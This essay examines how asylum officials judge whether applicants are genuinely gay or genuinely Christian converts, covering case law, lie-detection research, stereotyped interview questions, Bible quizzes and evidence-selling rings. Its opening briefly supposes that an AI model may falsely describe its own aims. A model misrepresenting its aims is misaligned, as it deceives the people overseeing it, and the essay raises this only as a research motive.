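# Testing sincerity in asylum claims based on sexual orientation or religious conversion, and what it suggests about inspecting AI internals

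## What asylum officials must decide about a person's inner life

Asylum is the protection that a state gives to foreigners who would face persecution in their own country. Most applicants describe events, such as an arrest or a beating, and an official has to decide whether those events happened. Other claims depend on the applicant's inner life. A man says that he is gay and that his country imprisons gay men, or a woman says that she has left Islam for Christianity and that the police would punish her for it. The official must then decide whether the man is gay or whether the woman believes, which nobody can observe. States have tried quizzes, psychological tests and measurements of sexual arousal, and courts have forbidden several of these methods. Artificial intelligence researchers now have a related problem. A model's output can include a description of its aims, which may be false,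 and researchers would like to check that description against the numbers inside the model.

### Who counts as a refugee

The law starts from the 1951 Geneva Convention, which defines a refugee as someone outside their own country who cannot or will not return because of a "well-founded fear of being persecuted". The persecution must be for one of five reasons: race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, so a man fleeing a moneylender may be in mortal danger and still not be a refugee. *A and Others v Staatssecretaris van Veiligheid en Justitie* (2014), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union that lawyers usually call A, B and C, opens with this definition.

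The Convention's list names religion but not sexual orientation, which comes under "particular social group". The EU's Qualification Directive of 2004, which turned the Convention into common rules for the member states, set two conditions for such a group. Its members must share something innate, a background they cannot change, or a belief so basic to their identity that nobody should have to give it up. The society around them must also see them as different. Depending on the country, a shared sexual orientation can satisfy both conditions. *Opinion of Advocate General Sharpston* (Sharpston, 2014) recounts that the EU Court confirmed this in 2013. An Advocate General advises the Court before the judges rule, and Sharpston's opinion in A, B and C discusses the problem of proof in more detail than the judgment does.

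A gay applicant qualifies as a refugee only if he or she also has a well-founded fear of persecution, so a gay man from a country that leaves gay men alone does not qualify on that ground.

### How a statement becomes a fact

An EU asylum assessment has two stages. The official first establishes the facts of the case, then applies the law to determine whether they amount to persecution for one of the five reasons. Credibility assessment, which means deciding which of the applicant's statements to accept as fact, belongs to the first stage. States may require the applicant to supply evidence, but they must cooperate in assessing it. Under the 2014 judgment, a person's own declaration of sexual orientation is only a starting point.

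What happens when the declaration is all there is? Article 4(5) of the 2004 directive deals with statements that no document or other evidence supports. Officials may not demand confirmation of such a statement if the applicant meets all five of these conditions:

- The applicant has made a genuine effort to substantiate the claim.
- The applicant has handed over all the relevant material he or she has, with a satisfactory explanation for anything missing.
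- The statements are coherent and plausible, and they do not conflict with what the authorities know about the case or the country.
- The applicant asked for protection at the earliest possible time, or has a good reason for the delay.
- The applicant has established his or her general credibility.

Sharpston thought it "virtually inevitable" that these conditions would apply to claims about orientation. They concern the applicant's conduct in the procedure, the quality of the story and the applicant's trustworthiness, but not the orientation itself. An official who is satisfied on all of these accepts the orientation too. The last condition is nearly circular, since officials will believe an applicant's unsupported statement because they already find the applicant believable.

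At the time of A, B and C, Dutch policy allowed doubts about one part of an account to count against all the others. The three applicants objected that a man may give an unconvincing account of his escape and still be gay, which seems plainly right.

An applicant who fails one of the conditions does not lose automatically. The CJEU held that the applicant's statements then "may require confirmation". A warrant or a newspaper report might confirm a claim about a political arrest, but it is hard to say what would confirm a claim to be gay. Much of the history of strange tests and intimate evidence follows from that difficulty.

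A principle called the benefit of the doubt works in the applicant's favour. Applicants have often fled without papers, so an official should accept a credible account even if parts of it can't be proved, unless there is good reason not to. Sharpston added the usual limit that applicants must explain discrepancies when there are strong reasons to question their account. A 2011 directive replaced the 2004 one and kept the five conditions, and a 2024 regulation replaced the 2011 directive in July 2026. ECRE (2025), the European Council on Refugees and Exiles, a network of refugee organisations, compared the regulation with the 2011 directive. The five conditions have become four, because the timing of the application is now one factor within general credibility. The regulation also mentions the benefit of the doubt for the first time, but in recital 27 of the preamble, whereas ECRE had wanted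 it in an article. ECRE still worries that officials will hold missing documents and late applications against people.

*Evidentiary Assessment in Refugee Status Determination and the EU Qualification Directive* points out that Article 4 of the 2004 directive regulates selected aspects of evidence and was never a full method for assessing it. Neither that directive nor its companion on procedures contained rules for judging credibility, so each state worked out its own rules.

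### How sure the official has to be

A standard of proof is how certain a decision-maker must be before accepting a claim. Ordinary civil courts use the balance of probabilities, meaning the claim must be more likely true than not. Asylum law has generally set a lower standard, at least for the danger an applicant would face if returned.

In 2014, Sharpston set only an upper limit on the standard of proof for EU asylum claims. She reasoned that a standard such as "beyond reasonable doubt" would make claims nearly impossible and so would breach the directive, and that officials should not ask applicants to "prove" their orientation, because nobody can. The Court stated a standard on 4 June 2026 in a case called Ebilum. According to NEAIS (2026), a newsletter on European asylum law, the judges read "well-founded fear" as a reasonable likelihood of persecution. The EU asylum agency's *Quarterly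 Overview of Asylum Case Law* (EUAA, 2026) reports the ruling in similar terms. This standard applies to the danger an applicant would face on return, while officials still assess the trait itself by coherence and plausibility.

British courts had used almost the same words for some thirty-five years. In the Upper Tribunal's *JCK (Botswana) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2024), Judge Bruce justified the lower standard on the grounds that refugees have difficulty proving their claims and that a mistake can have grave consequences. Tribunals did not always keep to this standard. In the Court of Appeal's *MAH Egypt v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2023), the judges found that the tribunal below had in substance applied too high a standard and demanded corroboration that the law does not require. According to a case summary by EIN (2023), a British immigration law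 network, the tribunal had used the phrase "lower standard of proof" many times without ever stating what the standard was.

Parliament changed the rule for claims made from 28 June 2022. Under section 32 of the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, the official must decide two questions on the balance of probabilities: first, whether the applicant has the relevant characteristic or the persecutor attributes it to them, and then whether the applicant is in fact afraid. If the answer to both is yes, the official considers the risk of persecution, the protection available from the home state and the possibility of moving elsewhere in that country. The official still decides these matters on the older standard of reasonable likelihood.

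The change is hardest on claims based on traits that nobody can see. Suppose an official puts the chance that a man is gay at 40 per cent, and gay men in his country face near-certain imprisonment. Under the old approach, his claim might well have succeeded. Under section 32 it fails at the first step, however severe the danger.

Judge Bruce wrote that officials cannot see whether someone is gay or holds a belief "by making windows into souls", and that they should take care not to reject a claimed trait merely because they disbelieve the rest of the account. In that case, the Home Office had accepted that the applicant was a born-again Christian, but the first judge listed many inconsistencies in his story of attacks by relatives and concluded that he had no relevant characteristic. Judge Bruce called this an error, but the appeal failed because the finding that he faced no danger still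 stood. Judges still misapply the test. In the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2026-003170 & UI-2026-003171* (2026), the Home Office conceded that a judge had wrongly applied the civil standard to an entire claim.

American law comes closest to stating the required risk as a number. In INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca (1987), the US Supreme Court held that an applicant need not show that persecution is more likely than not, and gave a ten per cent chance as an example of a risk that could justify a well-founded fear. This lenient standard, too, applies to the risk of future persecution. The REAL ID Act of 2005 is stricter about the applicant's own account. Testimony alone can suffice if it is credible, persuasive and specific, but the official may ask for corroboration that the applicant could reasonably obtain.

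### The trait, the persecutor's belief and life after return

These cases combine three questions: whether the applicant has the sexual orientation or faith they claim, whether the persecutor will think they do, and how they will live after going home.

An invented claimant, Yusuf, comes from a country where the police arrest men for having sex with men. They raid a flat where he is playing cards with friends and write down his name. Yusuf is not gay, but the police believe he is and will treat him accordingly. EU law protects him because, under Article 10(2) of the directive, it is "immaterial whether the applicant actually possesses" the characteristic, provided that the persecutor attributes it to him. Lawyers call this an imputed characteristic. An official who spent the whole interview finding out whether Yusuf was attracted to men would not learn whether he was in danger.

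Suppose instead that there was no raid, and that Yusuf is gay, has told nobody and has married to please his parents. No persecutor suspects him, so his danger depends on how he would live after returning. In 2013 the EU Court held that the authorities cannot expect an applicant to stay safe by concealing his orientation or expressing it with restraint. It had taken a similar view of religion the year before, holding that a believer's ability to avoid danger by giving up certain practices is in principle irrelevant. In HJ (Iran) in 2010, the UK Supreme Court held that a man who would live discreetly is a refugee if fear of persecution is a material reason for it, but not if he would do so only because of his own temperament or to spare his family embarrassment. A British official may therefore have to predict both how the man would behave and why.

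In the final version, Yusuf is not gay. He invents the claim after arriving in Europe and posts photographs of himself at a Pride march to support it. A cousin sees them and tells the police, so Yusuf is now in real danger even though his claim began as a lie. The same problem arises when an insincere convert's baptism becomes known at home.

The Dutch government argued in A, B and C that its officials did not need to establish whether applicants really were gay. They needed only a plausible case that the applicants belonged to the group, or that persecutors regarded them as belonging to it. One reason officials still assess the trait itself is that some applicants have no past event to describe. An official can ask someone who was caught in a raid about the date, the street and the other people in the flat, but can't ask such questions of the married man who told nobody. His future danger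 depends entirely on his sexual orientation, so the official has to reach a view on it, even though it is the claim with the least evidence.

### Why the evidence is so thin

Everyone who made submissions to the Court in A, B and C, including governments, agreed that no objective method exists for verifying a person's orientation. Documents rarely help. A convert may have a baptism certificate, but it proves only that a ceremony took place. Gay applicants often have nothing on paper, and those from the most dangerous countries will have avoided keeping anything, since a letter or a photograph could have sent them to prison. A man who successfully hid his orientation for ten years leaves much the same record as a straight man. Shame may also keep a gay applicant from speaking freely to a stranger in uniform or to an interpreter from his own community.

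Incentives make these claims harder to judge, because asylum is valuable and an applicant without another ground for protection has a reason to claim this one. Sharpston wrote of "bogus claimants who have schooled themselves" for the interview. Officials look for coherence and plausibility, which rehearsal improves, while a frightened person telling the truth for the first time may be vague and get the order of events wrong.

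### Two kinds of mistake

An official can make a false rejection, which refuses a genuine claimant, or a false acceptance, which grants asylum to someone whose claim is not genuine. A falsely rejected claimant may be sent back to prison, violence or death. After a false acceptance, the host state provides a residence permit and support to someone who does not qualify, and if such cases become common, officials may grow more suspicious of genuine applicants. False acceptances are also easier to correct, because EU law obliges states to withdraw a status they granted by mistake, while a false rejection can't be corrected once the claimant has been deported and killed. Low standards of proof reflect this difference, since they lead to more false acceptances but fewer false rejections.

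Measuring how often either mistake occurs requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the right answer. A psychologist running an experiment on lying has it because she told some participants to lie, but an asylum authority almost never does. Appeals don't provide it either, because the judge is usually reassessing much the same evidence. Without ground truth, nobody knows the base rate, which is the share of genuine cases among those officials examine. Grant rates can't substitute for the base rate because they come from the same decisions whose accuracy is in doubt.

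### Judging sincerity by watching

With so little other evidence available, officials consider the applicant's demeanour. Sharpston wanted the deciding official to see the applicant in person, and considered that where nothing corroborates a claimed orientation, demeanour is "of equal importance" to the account. The Court's judgment in A, B and C does not address demeanour. In the United States, the REAL ID Act expressly permits officials to weigh it.

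The research gives Sharpston's view little support. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without special aids or training. On average they judged 54 per cent of statements correctly, when chance would give 50. They recognised 61 per cent of the true statements and only 47 per cent of the lies. They did better with lies they could hear than with lies they could only see, which counts against watching faces. Speakers also looked more deceptive when they had a strong motive to be believed, as every asylum applicant does.

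Experience does not seem to make people much better at detecting lies. Michael Aamodt and Heather Custer, in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (2006), pooled studies of police officers, judges and other professionals and found them no more accurate than students. A later synthesis by Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond, *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011), found that the similarity between how liars and truthful people behave was a bigger problem than people watching for the wrong signs, a popular explanation that had suggested training could help.

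Unlike these experiments, an asylum interview can last for hours and lets the official compare answers with known facts about a country, so the 54 per cent is not an estimate of how well asylum systems perform. It does give reason to doubt judgments based on a person's manner, which matter more when fewer facts can be checked. Listeners in the experiments also usually shared a language and a culture with the speaker, an advantage that an official questioning a stranger through an interpreter lacks.

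Suppose an official judges 1,000 applicants by manner alone, at the accuracy rates that Bond and DePaulo found, and 800 of the applicants are genuine. The official wrongly rejects 312 genuine applicants and correctly rejects 94 false ones, so about three-quarters of those refused deserved protection. If only 500 are genuine, the official wrongly rejects 195 and correctly rejects 235, so 45 per cent of the refusals are mistakes. With the official's accuracy unchanged, the share of mistaken refusals depends on the base rate, the proportion of applicants who are genuine, which nobody knows in real asylum work.

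## Questions based on stereotypes of gay people

An official who can't see an applicant's sexual orientation can look for visible things that tend to go with it. The official assumes that gay people dress or speak in a certain way, have gay friends, go to bars and parades, and have never wanted anyone of the opposite sex. The official then asks about these things, or simply looks at the applicant, and counts every mismatch against the claim.

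Inferring a hidden trait from its signs is reasonable in principle, but a sign has probative value, meaning it helps tell a true claim from a false one, only if genuine claimants show it more often than false ones do. Nobody can measure this for asylum applicants without independently knowing whose claims are true. There is reason to doubt that genuine claimants do show such signs more often, because many applicants come from places where showing them could get them killed.

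### The Iranian who did not understand the question

Australian courts gave the code WAAG to an Iranian man who arrived in June 2000 and later claimed protection as a gay man. He described relationships with a schoolmate, a factory supervisor, a fellow soldier and a man he had met in his father's supermarket. He said his father denounced him to the Revolutionary Court after a row in the shop. The Refugee Review Tribunal, which reconsidered officials' refusals, accepted that gay men in Iran were a particular social group but did not believe he was gay.

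The tribunal member was "strongly struck" that the applicant seemed to know nothing of the "world" of Iranian gay men, such as the parks and underground networks described in Canadian country reports. He wrote that he should not expect every gay man in Iran to take an interest in Oscar Wilde, Alexander the Great, Greco-Roman wrestling, Bette Midler or Madonna, but he was surprised that the applicant could name nothing around him that stirred his emotions or his sense of dignity. He thought an isolated man would have gone looking for such things.

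At the hearing the member suggested that being different could become "the lens through which you see the whole world". As an example, he asked whether the applicant would take notice if a gay Egyptian novelist who writes about love between men won the Nobel Prize and Iran banned him. The applicant said that he did not understand. The member replied that he had asked this question many times, in many ways, and wondered why the applicant had not seized on it. The applicant's answer suggested that he thought of his homosexuality as something he was born with, and the member told him to wind up his thoughts on the subject.

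The member's theory may well fit some people, but it is a very weak test for a man who had worked in a factory, an army unit and a grocery. In his disclaimer about Wilde and Madonna, the member dropped those particular examples but still demanded that the applicant produce something similar. He also found it suspicious that the applicant's account of his love life contained no unrequited attractions and "no unwelcome suitors, no mistakes".

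A federal magistrate set the refusal aside because the tribunal had used a "pre-formed template" for all gay men. The minister appealed, and the Federal Court of Australia restored the refusal in *Minister for Immigration & Multicultural & Indigenous Affairs v SBAN* (2002). Australian law at the time protected tribunal decisions from most review, so the appeal depended on whether the tribunal member had acted in bad faith. A decision-maker who honestly holds a mistaken picture of gay life has not acted in bad faith. Two of the three judges went further and called it "perfectly legitimate" to test a claim by the knowledge or attitudes that members of a group might be expected to have. The third agreed with the result but thought that some of the member's language may have been inappropriate.

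The tribunal also had reasons unrelated to culture for refusing the claim. The applicant had not mentioned homosexuality in his first interview, he had left Iran legally on his own passport, and an expert thought his Iranian police document was fraudulent. The tribunal may have reached the right answer, but it's hard to see how the question about the novelist helped.

*Tribunal needs reviewing*, in the Australian gay publication Star Observer, later described tribunal members in the case asking an Iranian about Wilde and Madonna. Those names appear in the passages quoted in the appeal judgment only where the tribunal lists interests it did not require. A British judge did ask a Ugandan woman whether she had read Wilde, according to University of Southampton research reported in The Observer's *Home Office wouldn't believe I was gay*.

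### American judges who looked for effeminacy

Topel (2017), in *So, What Should I Ask Him to Prove that He's Gay?*, describes many US immigration judges as understanding, and some as stereotyping and bullying applicants. An immigration judge's decision can be appealed to the Board of Immigration Appeals and then to a federal appeals court. The appeals court defers heavily on facts and considers only whether "substantial evidence" supports the factual findings, meaning evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. Appeals courts have still overturned several decisions under this test.

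In the Eighth Circuit's *Shahinaj v. Gonzales* (2007), an Albanian asylum seeker said that police had beaten and sexually assaulted him after he reported election fraud, and had insulted him for being gay. The immigration judge disbelieved him, writing that nothing in his dress, mannerisms or speech suggested homosexuality and that he had never reported the assault to a gay organisation. The judge added that in his experience more than three-quarters of gay Albanian applicants claimed to have been election observers.

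The Board deleted these remarks but upheld the refusal, partly because Shahinaj had no evidence to corroborate that he was gay. The appeals court rejected this decision because the Board had not explained how the judge's other findings were unaffected by his bias, or how they could support the outcome without the ones it had deleted. The remark about election observers is the most interesting of the three, because a story that many applicants share might come from a common script. But the judge based it on other people's cases, which were not in evidence.

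The Tenth Circuit's *Razkane v. Holder* (2009) involved a different use of the same stereotype. Razkane was a Moroccan whose neighbour had held a knife to his neck and told him he was better dead than gay. The judge found him "an essentially credible witness" and did not dispute his orientation. Razkane had missed the deadline for asylum and was seeking a related protection, which required him to show that persecution was more likely than not. The judge therefore asked whether Moroccans would recognise him as gay.

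That question is legitimate because the danger depends on what persecutors believe. The government's lawyer asked it of Razkane, who said that people would identify him by how he talked, dressed and moved. She then asked his expert on Morocco what would happen to a man who looked gay in the street, and the expert answered that he did not know what looking gay meant. The judge decided the matter on his own observation that Razkane did not dress in an effeminate way or have effeminate mannerisms. But the neighbour had apparently worked out that Razkane was gay, and Razkane thought it was because of the company he kept. The Tenth Circuit held that the judge had turned a stereotype into evidence about Morocco, and that this style of judging would produce "unpredictable, inconsistent, and unreviewable results".

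Todorovic, a Serb, said that soldiers raped him, police beat him, and an attack on a gay-friendly bar put him in hospital for ten days. He had medical records of a fractured jaw, broken nose and broken collarbone. The immigration judge began his reasons by saying that he had studied Todorovic's demeanour "very carefully" and that Todorovic "does not appear to be overtly gay". The Eleventh Circuit's *Mladen Zeljko Todorovic v. U.S. Atty. Gen* (2010) noted that Todorovic had never claimed to be overtly gay. By his account, his persecutors knew he was gay for other reasons. He believed that a former classmate had exposed him in the army, and his boyfriend was an activist.

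Appeals courts ordinarily defer almost completely to a judge's finding on demeanour, because only that judge saw the witness. The Eleventh Circuit refused to defer here because the judge had presented a belief about how gay men look as an observation of this witness. The judge had also found inconsistencies in the witness's story, including one about anti-aircraft guns at a supposedly secret base. The court did not decide whether these inconsistencies mattered, because it could not rule out that the stereotype had determined the whole finding.

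The three courts sent the cases back for decisions based on evidence, without finding that any of the men was entitled to protection. Their ability to correct stereotyping also depends on judges stating their reasoning openly. If a judge holds the same stereotype of gay men but writes only that the witness seemed evasive, an appeals court has very little to overturn.

### What British inspectors found

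In early 2014 The Observer reported that a Home Office interviewer had asked an asylum applicant graphic questions about sex acts. The Home Secretary asked John Vine, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, to investigate, and that October he published *Inspection report on asylum claims on the grounds of sexual orientation* (ICIBI, 2014). A fifth of the interviews his team sampled contained stereotyping. More than a tenth contained questions he called unsatisfactory, meaning that they were likely to draw sexually explicit answers or cast doubt on the validity of same-sex relationships.

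These shares are rough, because the Home Office conceded that its staff had often failed to record which claims concerned sexual orientation. It promised better records so that later reviews could draw a larger random sample. Vine found no questions as graphic as those in The Observer, and most interviews complied with the guidance, according to EIN's *Chief Inspector issues new reports on asylum and sexual orientation*.

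The questions showed what interviewers expected gay applicants to be like. One asked an applicant, "Which annual gay events have you taken part in?" Another kept asking a man how many sexual partners he had had and, when he could not remember, suggested "Less than 100?" A lesbian said that officials had questioned her feminine appearance. For *Gay and lesbian asylum seekers face 'intrusive' sexual questions*, Fearn (2014) also spoke to a Cameroonian woman who had a British partner, but officials refused to believe that the two were a couple.

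HuffPost UK's *The Graphic Questions The Home Office Is Still Asking LGBT Asylum Seekers* quotes Vine's warning that an applicant asked the question about annual events "might feel pressured to embellish evidence". This is a serious defect in a test of honesty, because a truthful applicant can infer from the question which lie would help. If the official later catches the lie, it damages the credibility of the rest of a true account.

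Vine found no direct correlation between bad questions and refusals, which the Home Office welcomed. This is somewhat reassuring, but an equal refusal rate does not show that officials refused the right people. Unsatisfactory questions were more common in the detained fast track, where the Home Office held applicants in custody and decided their cases quickly. PinkNews' *Report tells Home Office* (2014) quotes Vine as saying that appeals in these cases succeeded at more than double the rate for fast-track claims as a whole. Appeal decisions can also be wrong, but the gap suggests a problem with the first decisions.

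The Home Office accepted seven of his eight recommendations in full and one in part. Senior staff were already checking every interview and decision in such claims, and they continued until at least the end of the year. New guidance told officials not to stereotype, as PinkNews' *Home Office caseworkers must not stereotype gay asylum seekers* (2015) reported in February 2015. Lord Bates, a Home Office minister, confirmed to the House of Lords that July that the department had issued the guidance (Hansard, 2015).

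The UK Lesbian and Gay Immigration Group, a charity, examined 48 interviews and refusal letters from March 2015 to December 2017, along with 32 appeal decisions (EIN, *UKLGIG says Home Office's decision-making in LGBTQI+ asylum claims is still falling short*). Persistent questions about sexual practices no longer seemed to be a problem, but some officials still made assumptions about orientation, particularly with women (PinkNews, *Home Office routinely disbelieves LGBT asylum claims, says new report*, 2018).

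Another instruction, in 2016, was praised for focusing on applicants' identity instead of their conduct. *'It felt like they were looking for something very specific'* (Powell, 2020) uses interviews from Powell's doctoral research to examine the stereotypes that remained in the instruction. Asking about identity has its own risk, which is clearest in the Dutch demand that applicants describe their self-discovery.

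The old stereotypes have also persisted in places. In *Why the Home Office rejects so many LGBTQ asylum claims* (City St George's, 2019), a Nigerian refugee recalls an interviewer telling him, "You don't look gay, you look like any other man". Inspectors still found "confrontational or insensitive questioning" in a later review, reported by PinkNews (2021). Some decision-makers told the inspectors they lacked the confidence or skill to handle these claims, and productivity targets left little time for the longer interviews that such claims can need.

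### Bisexual applicants, husbands and mothers

Where families arrange marriages and the police hunt gay men, marrying a woman is both expected of a gay man and his best available cover. The more dangerous the country, the more gay men we should expect to be married, and the weaker marriage becomes as evidence that a man is not gay. But the stereotype used in these interviews excludes partners of the opposite sex, so a wife or child looks like strong evidence against a man's claim to be gay.

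Officials draw the same inference about women, even from sex the women did not want or later regretted. One interviewer in Vine's sample asked a Ghanaian lesbian who had been raped by prison guards how she could have gone against everything she believed in and slept with a man on another occasion. The UK Lesbian and Gay Immigration Group found that the Home Office had refused one woman partly because she had felt no attraction to women until later in life. An official who believes that sexual orientation is apparent early and never changes will think such a history contradicts her claim.

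Bisexual applicants have a harder problem, because they cannot explain their opposite-sex relationships as a cover. An official who sorts people into gay and straight may conclude that a man with a girlfriend is straight and lying. An official who accepts that he is bisexual may still object that he could go home and stay safe by choosing women. This would require him to hide part of his orientation, and the EU Court's 2013 ruling against expecting concealment seems to exclude it.

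Mislabelling a claimant's sexual orientation can make a consistent account look inconsistent. In a July 2017 interview in the charity's study, the official referred to a claimant as gay although the claimant had said bisexual. If a file says "gay" and the claimant later mentions an old girlfriend, the next reader sees a discrepancy that the interviewer created. Persecutors have no reason to distinguish between gay and bisexual people. Moroccan law, as the Tenth Circuit described it, punishes homosexual conduct, so it can apply to married men as well as single ones.

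### Signs that an applicant can acquire

Anyone can learn what officials expect and supply it. A straight man can go to a Pride march or a gay bar and easily take photographs there.

Some decision-makers have responded by giving such evidence little weight. *Tribunal finds Malawi asylum seeker not gay despite attending Pride* (The Irish Times, July 2026) reported the case of a man who said that he had suffered violence and threats in Malawi because of his orientation. The tribunal found that he was not gay, although he had produced photographs of himself at a Pride parade and had taken part in LGBTQI+ activities. Given the British question about annual gay events, applicants may look suspicious if they stay away from Pride, yet attending may not help them. An official who thinks attendance is no evidence that a man is gay cannot consistently treat absence as evidence that he is straight.

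If such evidence is sold, applicants who have it can even become less likely to be genuine than those who don't. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 applicants are genuine, and 40 per cent of the genuine applicants and 10 per cent of the others have Pride photographs. Of the 340 people with photographs, 320 are genuine, or 94 per cent, against 73 per cent of those without. If advisers then sell photographs until 90 per cent of the false claimants have them, only 64 per cent of the people with photographs are genuine, against 96 per cent of those without. The genuine applicants have not changed, but an official who still rewards photographs now favours the group less likely to be genuine.

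British investigators suspect a trade of this kind, according to a BBC account reprinted in Stewart (2026), *U.K. says arrestees helped straight Bangladeshi asylum-seekers pretend to be gay*. On 6 October 2026 immigration officers in London arrested two people on suspicion of fraud and immigration offences and a third on suspicion of being in the country illegally. The Home Office alleges that a network linked to a Bangladeshi LGBT group charged £1,000 to £4,500 for staged photographs, letters of support and letters from supposed partners. The department is reviewing more than 100 claims, and one of its investigators said that some false ones had "undoubtedly" succeeded.

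The arrests followed a BBC investigation in April into other advisers and another group. One adviser offered an undercover reporter a "comprehensive package" that included photographs at gay clubs. A man at one of the group's events said nobody there was gay. The adviser later denied offering to fabricate anything and said there had been a misunderstanding. The group's founder said it did not create or support false evidence, and that it was not the group's job to judge whether anyone was gay.

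According to the Home Office, asylum caseworkers first noticed patterns across suspicious claims. The group often vouched for men only after officials had refused them asylum on political grounds, and one man did not mention his sexuality until nine years after his first claim. The American judge attempted the same kind of reasoning with his Albanian election observers, but here investigators spent months gathering evidence that a court can examine. That evidence concerns how someone produced a document, which investigators can establish without a theory of gay life.

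Even proof that evidence was fabricated would leave some doubt about whether a particular applicant's claim was false. Shame can delay a true disclosure for years, and a frightened gay man with no photographs may buy some because he has heard that officials want them. Shahanur Islam, who leads a Bangladeshi human rights group in France, said that the alleged scam has "devastating consequences" for genuine applicants. They will presumably face more suspicion when they present real letters and photographs.

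### The case for asking about social life

Officials do have a reason to ask about friends, partners and places. The Home Office told Vine that it tries to establish an applicant's orientation by asking about orientation, not sexual behaviour. If sexual behaviour is rightly off limits and social life is too, officials have little to go on except the applicant's own declaration. Questions about social life can also bring out facts that an official may be able to check.

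The Australian judges defended a broader practice, in which the official decides what a member of the group ought to know. They compared it to asking a professed Catholic about doctrine and ritual, and admitted that a questioner might get the doctrine wrong or expect too much of an average believer. The comparison fits sexual orientation poorly, because a church has teachings that its members can learn, whereas a man can be attracted to men without knowing anything about other gay people, and a man hiding his orientation may have deliberately avoided learning about them.

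Questions about the life an applicant has described avoid most of this difficulty. Todorovic said that men with bats and chains had attacked a bar in Belgrade and that his boyfriend belonged to a gay rights organisation. Without any view on how a gay Serb behaves, an official could have asked him about the layout of the bar, compared the hospital records with the date of the attack and looked into the organisation. The EU Court left room for such questions in 2014, when it forbade officials to rely on stereotypes alone.

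## Bible quizzes for Christian converts

The Australian judges compared questions about gay culture to asking a Catholic about doctrine. Officials in several countries do ask questions about doctrine of people who say they have left Islam or another faith for Christianity, and have counted wrong answers against them. These questions look more promising than ones about gay culture because an official can look up the answers.

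### What British officials asked

*Fleeing Persecution*, a June 2016 report on asylum claims based on religion, concluded that caseworkers were still asking converts "Bible trivia" questions, and called this a very poor way to assess a conversion. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for International Freedom of Religion or Belief, an informal cross-party group of British MPs and peers with no power over the Home Office, published the report. It worked with the Asylum Advocacy Group, whose members include several Christian charities. More than twenty faith groups and charities sent evidence, according to Church Times' *Better tests sought for asylum-seeker converts* (2016).

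Christianity Today's *Can You Name All Ten Commandments?* (2016) lists nineteen questions that British officers had put to converts. A few are easy, such as where Jesus was born. Others are much harder, including how many chapters the book of John has, the names of all twelve disciples and the date of Pentecost. In the BBC's *Are Christian converts seeking asylum getting a raw deal?*, an Iranian convert called Mohammed said an official had asked him what colour the cover of the Bible was. He knew that Bibles come in different colours, and his own was red. He also could not recite all Ten Commandments from memory, and the Home Office refused his claim.

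Several of these questions have no single right answer. Protestant Bibles have 66 books, Catholic Bibles have 73 and Orthodox ones usually have more. Pentecost moves with Easter, so it has no fixed date. The magazine's answer key gives Lazarus as the person Jesus raised from the dead, but in the Gospels Jesus also raises a widow's son and Jairus's daughter.

Officials could also mark answers wrongly. Mark Miller, a clergyman in the north of England with many Iranian converts in his congregation, told Christianity Today about a convert who had to explain why God sent Jesus to earth. By Miller's account, the Home Office rejected the answer "to wipe out the sins of all humans", which most churches would prefer, and wanted "Jesus came to teach us how to behave". Another convert correctly named the last book of the Bible in Farsi, but lost the point because the official misunderstood.

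Home Office guidance already discouraged such interviews. Under the 2015 version, officials were supposed to ask how converts had encountered Christianity and what had drawn them to it. The department acknowledged that its caseworkers were qualified to judge answers to only the most basic factual questions. A wrong answer could damage a claim only if no reasonably well-informed person could take it seriously. The parliamentary group thought the policy was sound but faulted how it was applied, because officials with little understanding of religion worked from crib sheets. It asked for better training, closer checks on interpreters, cooperation with faith communities and a count of asylum claims based on religion.

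The BBC reported that week that the Home Office was studying the report. The department said it regularly reviewed its guidance in light of religious groups' views. It had no plans to record how many converts applied, because many claims rest on several overlapping grounds. Without those records, nobody can say how common the trivia questions were or how many refusals depended on them. The evidence came largely from organisations that support religious applicants, which would naturally hear more about bad interviews than good ones.

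The June 2022 version of the guidance kept the rule about basic questions. Rieder (2022), in *Assessing credibility in conversion-based asylum claims*, notes that it also warns officials not to expect too much of someone whose first church was an underground one. Rieder works for ADF International, a Christian legal advocacy organisation.

### Sincere Christians who would fail

Elizabeth Berridge, who chaired the parliamentary group, objected to the quiz because a genuine convert may not know the answers and an impostor can learn them. Surveys of Christians who have nothing to gain by pretending give some idea of how serious the first problem is.

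A few weeks before the British report came out, the American Bible Society and the polling firm Barna published figures on practising Christians in the United States. They counted people as practising if they called themselves Christian, considered their faith important and had been to church in the past month. Only 60 per cent could name the first five books of the Bible, and 46 per cent could identify Elizabeth as the mother of John the Baptist. An official who refused everyone unable to name those books would turn away four in ten of these Christians, even though they live in a country where Bibles are legal and nearly free.

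The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested believers and unbelievers on the same 32 questions about religion in 2010. Atheists and agnostics together averaged 20.9 correct answers, ahead of Protestants on 16.0 and Catholics on 14.7. Many of the questions concerned other religions, which a Christian might have no reason to study. But on the twelve about the Bible and Christianity, atheists and agnostics still averaged 6.7, compared with 7.3 for white evangelical Protestants and 6.0 for the public as a whole. In 2019, on a new set of 32 questions, atheists averaged 17.9, evangelical Protestants 15.5 and Catholics 14.0.

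A gap of about half a question in twelve is too small to sort individuals. Pew also found that education predicted scores better than anything else it measured, so a quiz partly tests schooling, and many Afghan applicants have had very little. The surveys do not show how often a quiz would err in an asylum office, because American atheists have lived among Christians all their lives, and many grew up in Christian homes. An Afghan Muslim who had not prepared would presumably score much lower, so a quiz might still catch an unprepared impostor.

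Converts from dangerous countries have had fewer chances to learn about Christianity than Americans, because they have less access to books and teachers. Miller gave the example of someone who found faith in a secret house church and could borrow a New Testament for a week. He said that person would not know when Pentecost falls. As with marriage among gay applicants, religious knowledge is least informative about sincerity where the danger is greatest.

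### Impostors who study

A magazine has published the questions with model answers, so anyone planning to fake a conversion can study them. Some applicants may also have had professional help. Christianity Today's *Road to Damascus Wasn't Enough* (2014) reports that prosecutors charged employees of at least ten New York law firms with taking part in a ring that coached Chinese applicants to make false claims of religious persecution.

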